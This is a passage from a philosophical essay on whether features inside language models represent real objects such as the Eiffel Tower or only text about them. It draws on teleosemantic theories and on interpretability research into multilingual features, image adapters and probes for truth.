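In the example about the tower's opening, tracking what people write helps the model most, although tracking what different descriptions have in common does save space. Facts about the tower help to the extent that people get them right. A model might still do best by representing both the correct year and the mistaken one, since careful writers are more likely than careless ones to give the correct year. The Othello example does not decide between the world and the text either. The rules and the list of moves determine the position whether or not anybody played on a physical board, so a state that tracks the position tracks something that can be calculated from the record. Nobody can calculate the tower's height in that way from a text that merely mentions the tower.

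Defenders of distal content can reply that this objection focuses too much on how training measures success. E helps to predict text because writers who have never met agree about the tower, and they agree because they are writing about the same object. The tower therefore helps explain why training favoured E. Dretske rejected a similar argument about the bacterium's magnet, but anyone who thinks he was wrong has a reason to accept the argument about E.

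Post-training gives Coelho Mollo and Millière a stronger case. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, and developers adjust the weights to make the chosen answers more probable. Training then favours internal states because they help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. These states can keep the function of helping the model give true answers even when it makes mistakes.

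In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu objects that such a history depends on the human judges for its connection with the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that fine-tuning, the further training that developers do in this stage, directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. Training selects for answers that the judges take to be true, so if every judge believes that the tower opened in the wrong year, it will reward the wrong year.

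The objection is serious, but its force depends on how the judges evaluate answers. If they rely on memory, training responds to their beliefs and not to the tower itself. If they check each answer against measurements of the tower, their beliefs vary with the tower, and a false answer will usually lose. Selection still goes through the judges, but natural selection also acts on toads through intermediate causes, such as the nourishment that reaches their cells. It matters more how common the judges' mistakes are and whether the judges share them. Where almost everyone makes the same mistake, nothing in post-training distinguishes what they believe from what is true.

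On this account, two networks with the same weights can differ in what they represent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence. They imagine a network that has only had pre-training and ends up, by extraordinary luck, with the same weights as one that has also had post-training. States that get their content from post-training in one network would lack that content in the other. So even with a complete record of when E is active, we could not tell whether it represents the tower unless we also knew the model's training history.

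### Learning with fixed weights

Dretske's 1986 argument relied on an animal's ability to learn new signs. During training, a model learns to respond to many new strings in the same way. Developers usually fix its weights when training ends, so the argument might not seem to apply to the finished model. But the argument also needs a lifelong function. Garson's kangaroo rat inherits one from its ancestors, and E does not. The weights are random at the start of training, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to E, let alone a function that stays the same while the signs change.

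A trained model can still adapt to what it reads. Suppose the first page of a document introduces "the Old Lady" as a name for the Eiffel Tower. If E becomes active at "the Old Lady" on the next page, the model seems to have acquired a new sign of the tower without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this ability, called in-context learning, can select, while the model is running, states that serve a task about the world.

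But the announcement is part of the token sequence that the model receives. While the weights stay the same, each complete sequence always has the same effect on E, and the model accepts sequences only up to a certain length. The list of sequences that activate E is therefore fixed and finite, though enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. If the stimulus is the whole sequence, R indicates the same list of stimuli for as long as the model is used once training is over, which Dretske's argument had to rule out.

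If this reply counts against the model, it also counts against the rat. We could treat everything the rat has ever sensed as one long stimulus. Its response to a smell today depends on its innate constitution and this history, so there may also be a fixed list of histories that cause R. We wouldn't normally describe a rat's learning this way, because its earlier experiences have changed the rat, and the present stimulus is only the smell. We can likewise treat "the Old Lady" as the model's stimulus and the traces of the announcement in the network's activity as a kind of memory. Whether the finished model meets the learning condition then depends on where we draw the line between its input and its state.

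Even on the more generous description, the new sign lasts only as long as the document stays in the input. In-context learning also gives us no reason to think that E had the function of indicating the tower to begin with.

### Is reading text a kind of perception?

Schulte's theory does not require learning, but he proposed it for perceptual representations. Neander's theory, on which it builds, is similarly limited. The summary of her book *A mark of the mental* describes it as a theory of nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representations, roughly those that do not require the perceiver to have concepts. A state that responds to descriptions of the Eiffel Tower in several languages looks more like a concept than like the toad's perception of something small and elongated.

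We might nevertheless treat token input as a model's only sense and ask what Schulte's theory would imply. Suppose a feature responds to the word "tower" whether it is in capitals, misspelt or split into different tokens. This is a modest kind of constancy, since the tokens vary while the word stays the same. According to the theory, the feature could represent the word rather than any particular token sequence. That would be a distal content of a sort, because the written word comes before the tokens in the causal chain.

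For E, the theory seems to select text about the Eiffel Tower as the content. Both the tower and text about it are normal causes of E, at least where the writers' information goes back to the tower. Neither is a disjunction, and if they are equally natural, Schulte's immediacy condition favours the text because it is the nearer cause, just as it favoured the doorbell over the visitor. To show that E represents the tower, a defender would have to show that "the Eiffel Tower" is a more natural candidate than "text about the Eiffel Tower".

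The result is less damaging than it looks, because the theory gives the same result for human readers. Someone who reads about the Eiffel Tower at home sees words on a page, and no theory of perception should imply that she sees the tower. Her thought is still about the tower, but the constancy of her vision doesn't explain why, since it only helps her recognise the words. If E represents the tower, the explanation is probably of the same kind. It would have to come from an account of concepts or testimony, which Schulte does not set out to provide.

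## Do features in language models stay constant across wordings, languages and images?

The Eiffel Tower feature E is an invented example, so it can't show whether real features are as constant as the argument needs. To find real ones, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks down a language model's activity into simpler parts. At each token, a layer of the language model produces a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates x as a sum of fixed patterns:

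x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each pattern d is a feature, the number f in front of it is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error in this approximation but also limits activity, so only a few of the many features are active at any token. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

### The same feature in several languages

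Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and they triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. The model also uses these features to produce its answer, because when the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", which they had found using an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

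They also compared paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped more. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than a smaller model's did, especially between languages with different alphabets. But Claude models generally accept images, so Haiku is not a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone.

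Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own text-only models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They extracted features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and gave each feature a score:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5,

where each p is the share of the feature's active texts that are in one of the five languages. A feature that is active only in French scores 0, one that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

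In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. This happened whether English made up 90 percent of the training text or only 20 percent. It also happened in a model trained on no English, so the shared features can't simply be English ones that the model translates other languages into. A model with only four layers did not show this pattern.

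As with E, this rules out a single token string as the content but gives no reason to prefer the object over the topic or the whole disjunction of strings. "Opposite" is arguably a relation between words anyway. One finding even suggests that some features track words rather than things. In a model that had seen all five languages equally often, Harrasse and colleagues found Arabic features that connect *qalb*, "heart", with the word's older sense of "change", though hearts and change have little in common except the history of that word.

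Similar processing for different languages is also weaker evidence of constancy than it may appear. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) examined translation by Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, between 56 ordered pairs of languages. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, were among the 20 most influential for all 56 pairs. This shows that the model uses some of the same components across languages, but a system can do that without representing what the text means.

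*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) studied NLLB-200, a text-only model trained to translate among 200 languages. Its measure of similarity between languages rose from 0.35 at the start of the part of the network that reads the text to 0.86 near the end, then fell to 0.80. Training a model to translate directly rewards this convergence, so it is less surprising here than in a model that only predicts the next token. Some of the similarity came from spelling. International words such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" scored 0.89, but the paper calls this artificially high because they look alike across languages.

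### Scripts and paraphrases

Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), the two versions of a sentence had no tokens in common but activated largely the same features. The overlap was greater in larger models. Even a paraphrase in the other script shared many features with the original, and the paper argues that a model is unlikely to have memorised such combinations.

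However, the same sentence in two scripts shared more features than two paraphrases in one script, so the features were more sensitive to the choice of words than to the letters. Features that represent words would behave this way. Some features could still represent things, because the comparison covers all of a sentence's features at once. Some of these presumably respond to style or grammar, so paraphrasing should reduce the overlap even if the feature for the sentence's topic stays active.

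Results for other languages are less encouraging. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) rewrote text in Hindi, Russian, Japanese and other languages in Latin letters and gave it to Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model. The features associated with each language changed almost completely, and the new ones also shared almost nothing with those for English. This does not contradict the Serbian result, because the researchers had selected features for being specific to a language, and a feature that marks a text as Hindi may well depend on Hindi's usual script. Still, *The Latin Substrate* (2026) also found that script matters. Text in Latin letters occupies a broad region of a model's internal space, while other scripts form tighter clusters. When a model produces Devanagari, the script of Hindi, pieces of words in Latin letters appear in its middle and upper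 layers before the Devanagari does.

Single features can also be imperfectly constant across paraphrases. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looked for features that correspond to personality traits, using 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The researchers had another model reword every text, to check that the features did not depend on particular phrases.

| Trait | Active on positive texts | Active on negative texts | Probability that the text is positive, given the feature |
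|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 0.75 |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 0.65 |

All of the features still passed the paper's test, which required only that a feature be active on at least a fifth of one set of texts and on 80 more texts in one set than in the other. They respond to differently worded texts, so none of them represents a particular phrase. But the probabilities in the last column, calculated from the counts, are far below the 1 that Dretske's definition requires. The features also don't always respond when the trait is present. The one for openness was inactive on more than half of the positive texts.

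### Features that respond without the name

The case for distal content is stronger when a feature responds to many kinds of evidence. Anthropic researchers described to Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but it activated features that are most active on that word in other texts. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which points to a gallbladder problem.

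These features represent more than the word "preeclampsia" or a mention of the disease. But they could still represent that a text gives its reader reason to suspect preeclampsia, rather than the disease itself. The patient was invented, so the text gave reason to suspect the disease although nobody had it. The researchers also stress that this is one brief case study with textbook symptoms.

Another of Haiku's features is active when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers found it active in ordinary sums and in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 would end about 39 minutes later. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a publication date of 1959 + 36 = 1995. These texts share hardly any vocabulary, and it is difficult to say what they have in common without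 mentioning the sum.

This is the situation Dretske described, in which the inputs behind one outcome have no identifiable physical property in common. The sum seems to be the simplest description of the inputs, so it would satisfy Schulte's preference for natural contents. But a sum is not a distant object. The model can work it out from the numbers in the text, as the Othello network could work out the board position from the list of moves. The feature is therefore good evidence that a model can abstract from wording, but not that it can represent something beyond the text.

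### Pictures and text in one model

The leading models of 2026 take images as well as text, so they have more than one input channel. In a common design, an image network divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into a form that the language model can process alongside text tokens.

Earlier research cited in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) found single units in CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with captions, that respond to pictures and text with similar meanings. More recent studies have looked at LLaVA, a family of language models further trained on images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1 percent of features most active when LLaVA 1.5 processed pictures of a class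 of object with the 1 percent most active when it processed text about that class. The two sets overlapped for most classes, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human raters examined features from a later version, LLaVA-NeXT, and judged more of them to be active on both text and images in later layers than in earlier ones.

Suppose E belongs to such a model and half of its activations come from photographs without captions. Given E, the probability that somebody has written about the tower is then only 1/2, so E does not carry that information on Dretske's definition. This rules out that E represents the topic as people write about it, which the experiments with text alone could not do. Photographs also reach the model without anybody deciding to put something into words, a step that every route to a text-only model shares. A photographer chooses where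 to point the camera, but the picture may show a closed gate that she did not notice.

The feature might still represent the disjunction "text about the tower or a picture of it", or the simpler condition that the input depicts the tower in words or in an image. "Depiction of the tower" is almost as natural a candidate as "text about the tower" was. A second channel therefore helps to exclude one proximal candidate but introduces another, as it did for the listener who could either hear the bell or see its hammer.

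It is also uncertain how often a model has one feature for both channels. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) allows that a concept may have different patterns for images and text. An autoencoder might then find two features for the tower, one for images and one for text. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) found that autoencoders adapted to image activity moved away from the language model's original features, mostly in the early layers, because the adapter's output differs from the activity that text produces.

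### Giving pictures to a text-only model

Researchers can also add images as a second channel after a model has learned only from text. Schwettmann and colleagues studied a system that combined GPT-J, a text-only language model, with BEIT, an image network trained without any text. Its designers left both networks unchanged and trained only a simple layer to connect them, using captioned pictures. Schwettmann and colleagues compare this setup to a question William Molyneux asked John Locke in 1688, whether someone born blind who gained sight would recognise by sight the objects she knew by touch. Researchers reported in 2011 that patients who gained sight through surgery could not do this immediately but learned to within days.

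The combined model could describe pictures, and Schwettmann and colleagues looked for the units in GPT-J that made this possible. One of them detected horses. When they switched off the 6,400 units that contributed most to a word in a caption, the probability of that word fell by 80 percent on average. Switching off 6,400 random units made little difference. The translation from pictures into words took place inside GPT-J, which had been trained only on text, and not in the adapter, because the words closest to the adapter's output matched the pictures no better than random words did.

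In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP to a text-only version of Gemma-2-2b without changing either network. They then applied existing autoencoders, which had been trained on the language model's activations on text. Another model judged whether any of the three most active features matched something in the picture. Matches became much more common in the middle-to-late layers, and the measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. So features identified and labelled from text alone also responded to pictures of the right kind. But CLIP learned from captions, so its representations of pictures may already be organised in a way that suits language.

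Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, replicated the result in two Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also text-only, the text features never came to describe the activity that pictures produced. When the researchers changed the adapter's training to penalise any image activity that the text autoencoder could not reproduce, pictures activated suitable text features in all the models.

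Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the language model uses these features. When they added the pattern for "dog" to the patches that showed a cat on a couch, the model described a dog on a couch. They tried such replacements on 100 pictures with Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, an image network trained without text. The replacement succeeded fully in 59 cases and partly in 28. With an adapter trained without the penalty, it succeeded in only 3. The text features therefore affected what the model reported about pictures, but mainly because the researchers had trained the adapter to use them.

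*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion with a different method. For each patch of an image, the researchers looked for words in sentences that produced the most similar activity. For nine of their 15 models, they trained adapters for text-only language models, including Llama3-8B, and left the language models unchanged. On average, 68 percent of patches were interpretable by this method, compared with 32 and 24 percent by two older methods that compare each patch with single vocabulary items. The disagreement with Kravets and colleagues may be partly due to what each group measured, since activity can resemble that of a suitable word even if an autoencoder can't reproduce it. The standard was also generous, because a patch counted as interpretable if one of five descriptions fitted it, even if the match was abstract or concerned something elsewhere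 in the picture.

An adapter seems to do for a language model what conditioning does for Garson's kangaroo rat, since a stimulus begins to cause a state that it never caused before. But the rat itself changes when it learns the smell, while here only the adapter learns and the language model stays the same. The model is more like a person with a device that turns light into patterns of touch she already understands. The rat also learns the smell because it accompanies snakes, whereas the adapter learns from captions, so it connects a picture with what people write about similar pictures. If everyone who wrote captions called ponies horses, pictures of ponies would activate the feature for "horse".

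Like the LLaVA experiments, these experiments rule out that the combined model's feature represents the topic as people write about it. They are weaker evidence about what the feature represented before the adapter was added. On Schulte's theory, the pictures came too late to be normal causes of the feature, like the new stimuli that Balthazar's imaginary species meets. A flexible enough adapter could also connect pictures of cats with the feature for "dog", and this would not show that the feature had been about cats all along.

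The success of such simple adapters is more informative. A linear map can't choose the best feature for each picture separately, so the relations among the text features must already resemble the relations among the pictures to some extent. This is some evidence that a model learns from text how things in the world are related. However, the feature's original content could still be the topic of the text. If people describe similar animals in similar ways, a feature that represents only text about horses would also resemble one that represents only text about donkeys.

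### What is written and what is so

As the example of the closed tower showed, the candidates no longer coincide when a text is false. Researchers look for states that distinguish truth from falsehood by training a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity as it processes statements labelled true or false.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, the probability that the same probes ranked a random true statement above a random false one was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, where 0.5 would be chance. The probes almost always scored the false statement higher. Such a probe would rate "Paris is not in France" as true. It seems to track whether Paris and France go together, regardless of what the sentence says about them.

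Negated statements can help show whether a probe tracks truth or a proximal surrogate, such as simple association between words. In the early layers, the probe's results fit the surrogate but not truth. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain factual statements also worked on negated ones, so word association alone can't explain their results.

If a model had a single state for truth, probes trained on different subjects should find the same one, but the evidence is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. These probes generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three text-only models, including an instruction-following version of the same Llama model,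 and found that most probes worked badly on tasks they weren't trained on. Different probes often relied on nearly unrelated patterns. The tasks may explain part of the conflict, because the second paper used probes to estimate how uncertain a model's answers were.

Another difficulty is that true statements tend to be likely ones. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish likely from unlikely next tokens in texts that did not state facts, and tested them on true and false statements. It reports that probes based on the paper's own summary of the network's processing transferred better than probes based on raw activity. To the extent that either kind transfers, a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting plausibility.

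Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain how a model could learn to distinguish truth from falsehood by predicting text. They trained a very small network on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so whether one statement is true helps to predict the next. The network first memorised individual facts and later developed a pattern that separated true statements from false ones. The researchers also found support for this explanation in larger pretrained models.

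This is a better reason to think that text-only models track something beyond wording, since a true and a false sentence can be equally well formed. But the mechanism rewards a model for encoding which statements occur together. If the writers who are right about most things share a mistake, that mistake will also occur among true statements, and the mechanism will reward the model for grouping it with them. The pattern could therefore follow what generally accurate writers say rather than what is true.

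High accuracy does not show whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 statements and that most people are wrong about 20 of them. A probe that followed common belief perfectly would still classify 98 percent correctly. A convincing test would have to consist mainly of statements like those 20, because facts on which everyone agrees cannot distinguish the two possibilities. It would also need to include mistakes that experts once shared. Careful and careless writers usually disagree about popular misconceptions, so a model can identify the truth in those cases by who is writing.

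### How much depends on the method?

Unlike a toad's T5(2) cells, which exist whether or not anyone records from them, a feature depends partly on the method researchers use to extract it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can function the same way without containing the same features. A larger autoencoder may also split a smaller one's general feature into narrower ones, such as one for the Eiffel Tower as a tourist sight and another for it as a piece of engineering. Neither narrow feature would be constant across all texts about the tower, although the smaller autoencoder's single feature would be.

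On Dretske's definition a state either occurs or doesn't, but a feature can be active to any degree, so whether it counts as constant also depends on the cut-off. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of features that are lost in this way when a sentence is reworded. One feature ranked 128th in strength in a sentence about ad blockers and 134th in a paraphrase. Despite this small drop, an autoencoder that kept only the top 128 would record it as absent from the paraphrase. In another example, a feature fell from 128th to 205th when "favorite color" became "most cherished color", which looks more like a real change in the model's response.

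These failures could make the model seem less constant than it is. Researchers could also overestimate its constancy, because a search through thousands of features for one that responds in every language may well find one. Harrasse and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over all the features in a layer. Replacing a feature and observing the effect also helps, since Haiku would not have given the opposite of "hot" in three languages if the feature had played no part in its processing.

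Even so, such an experiment shows only that a pattern has an effect, not that training favoured the pattern because of that effect. Researchers extract features from the network after training. If two autoencoders describe the same activity equally well using different features, it is unclear which features, if any, have the functions that Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory requires.
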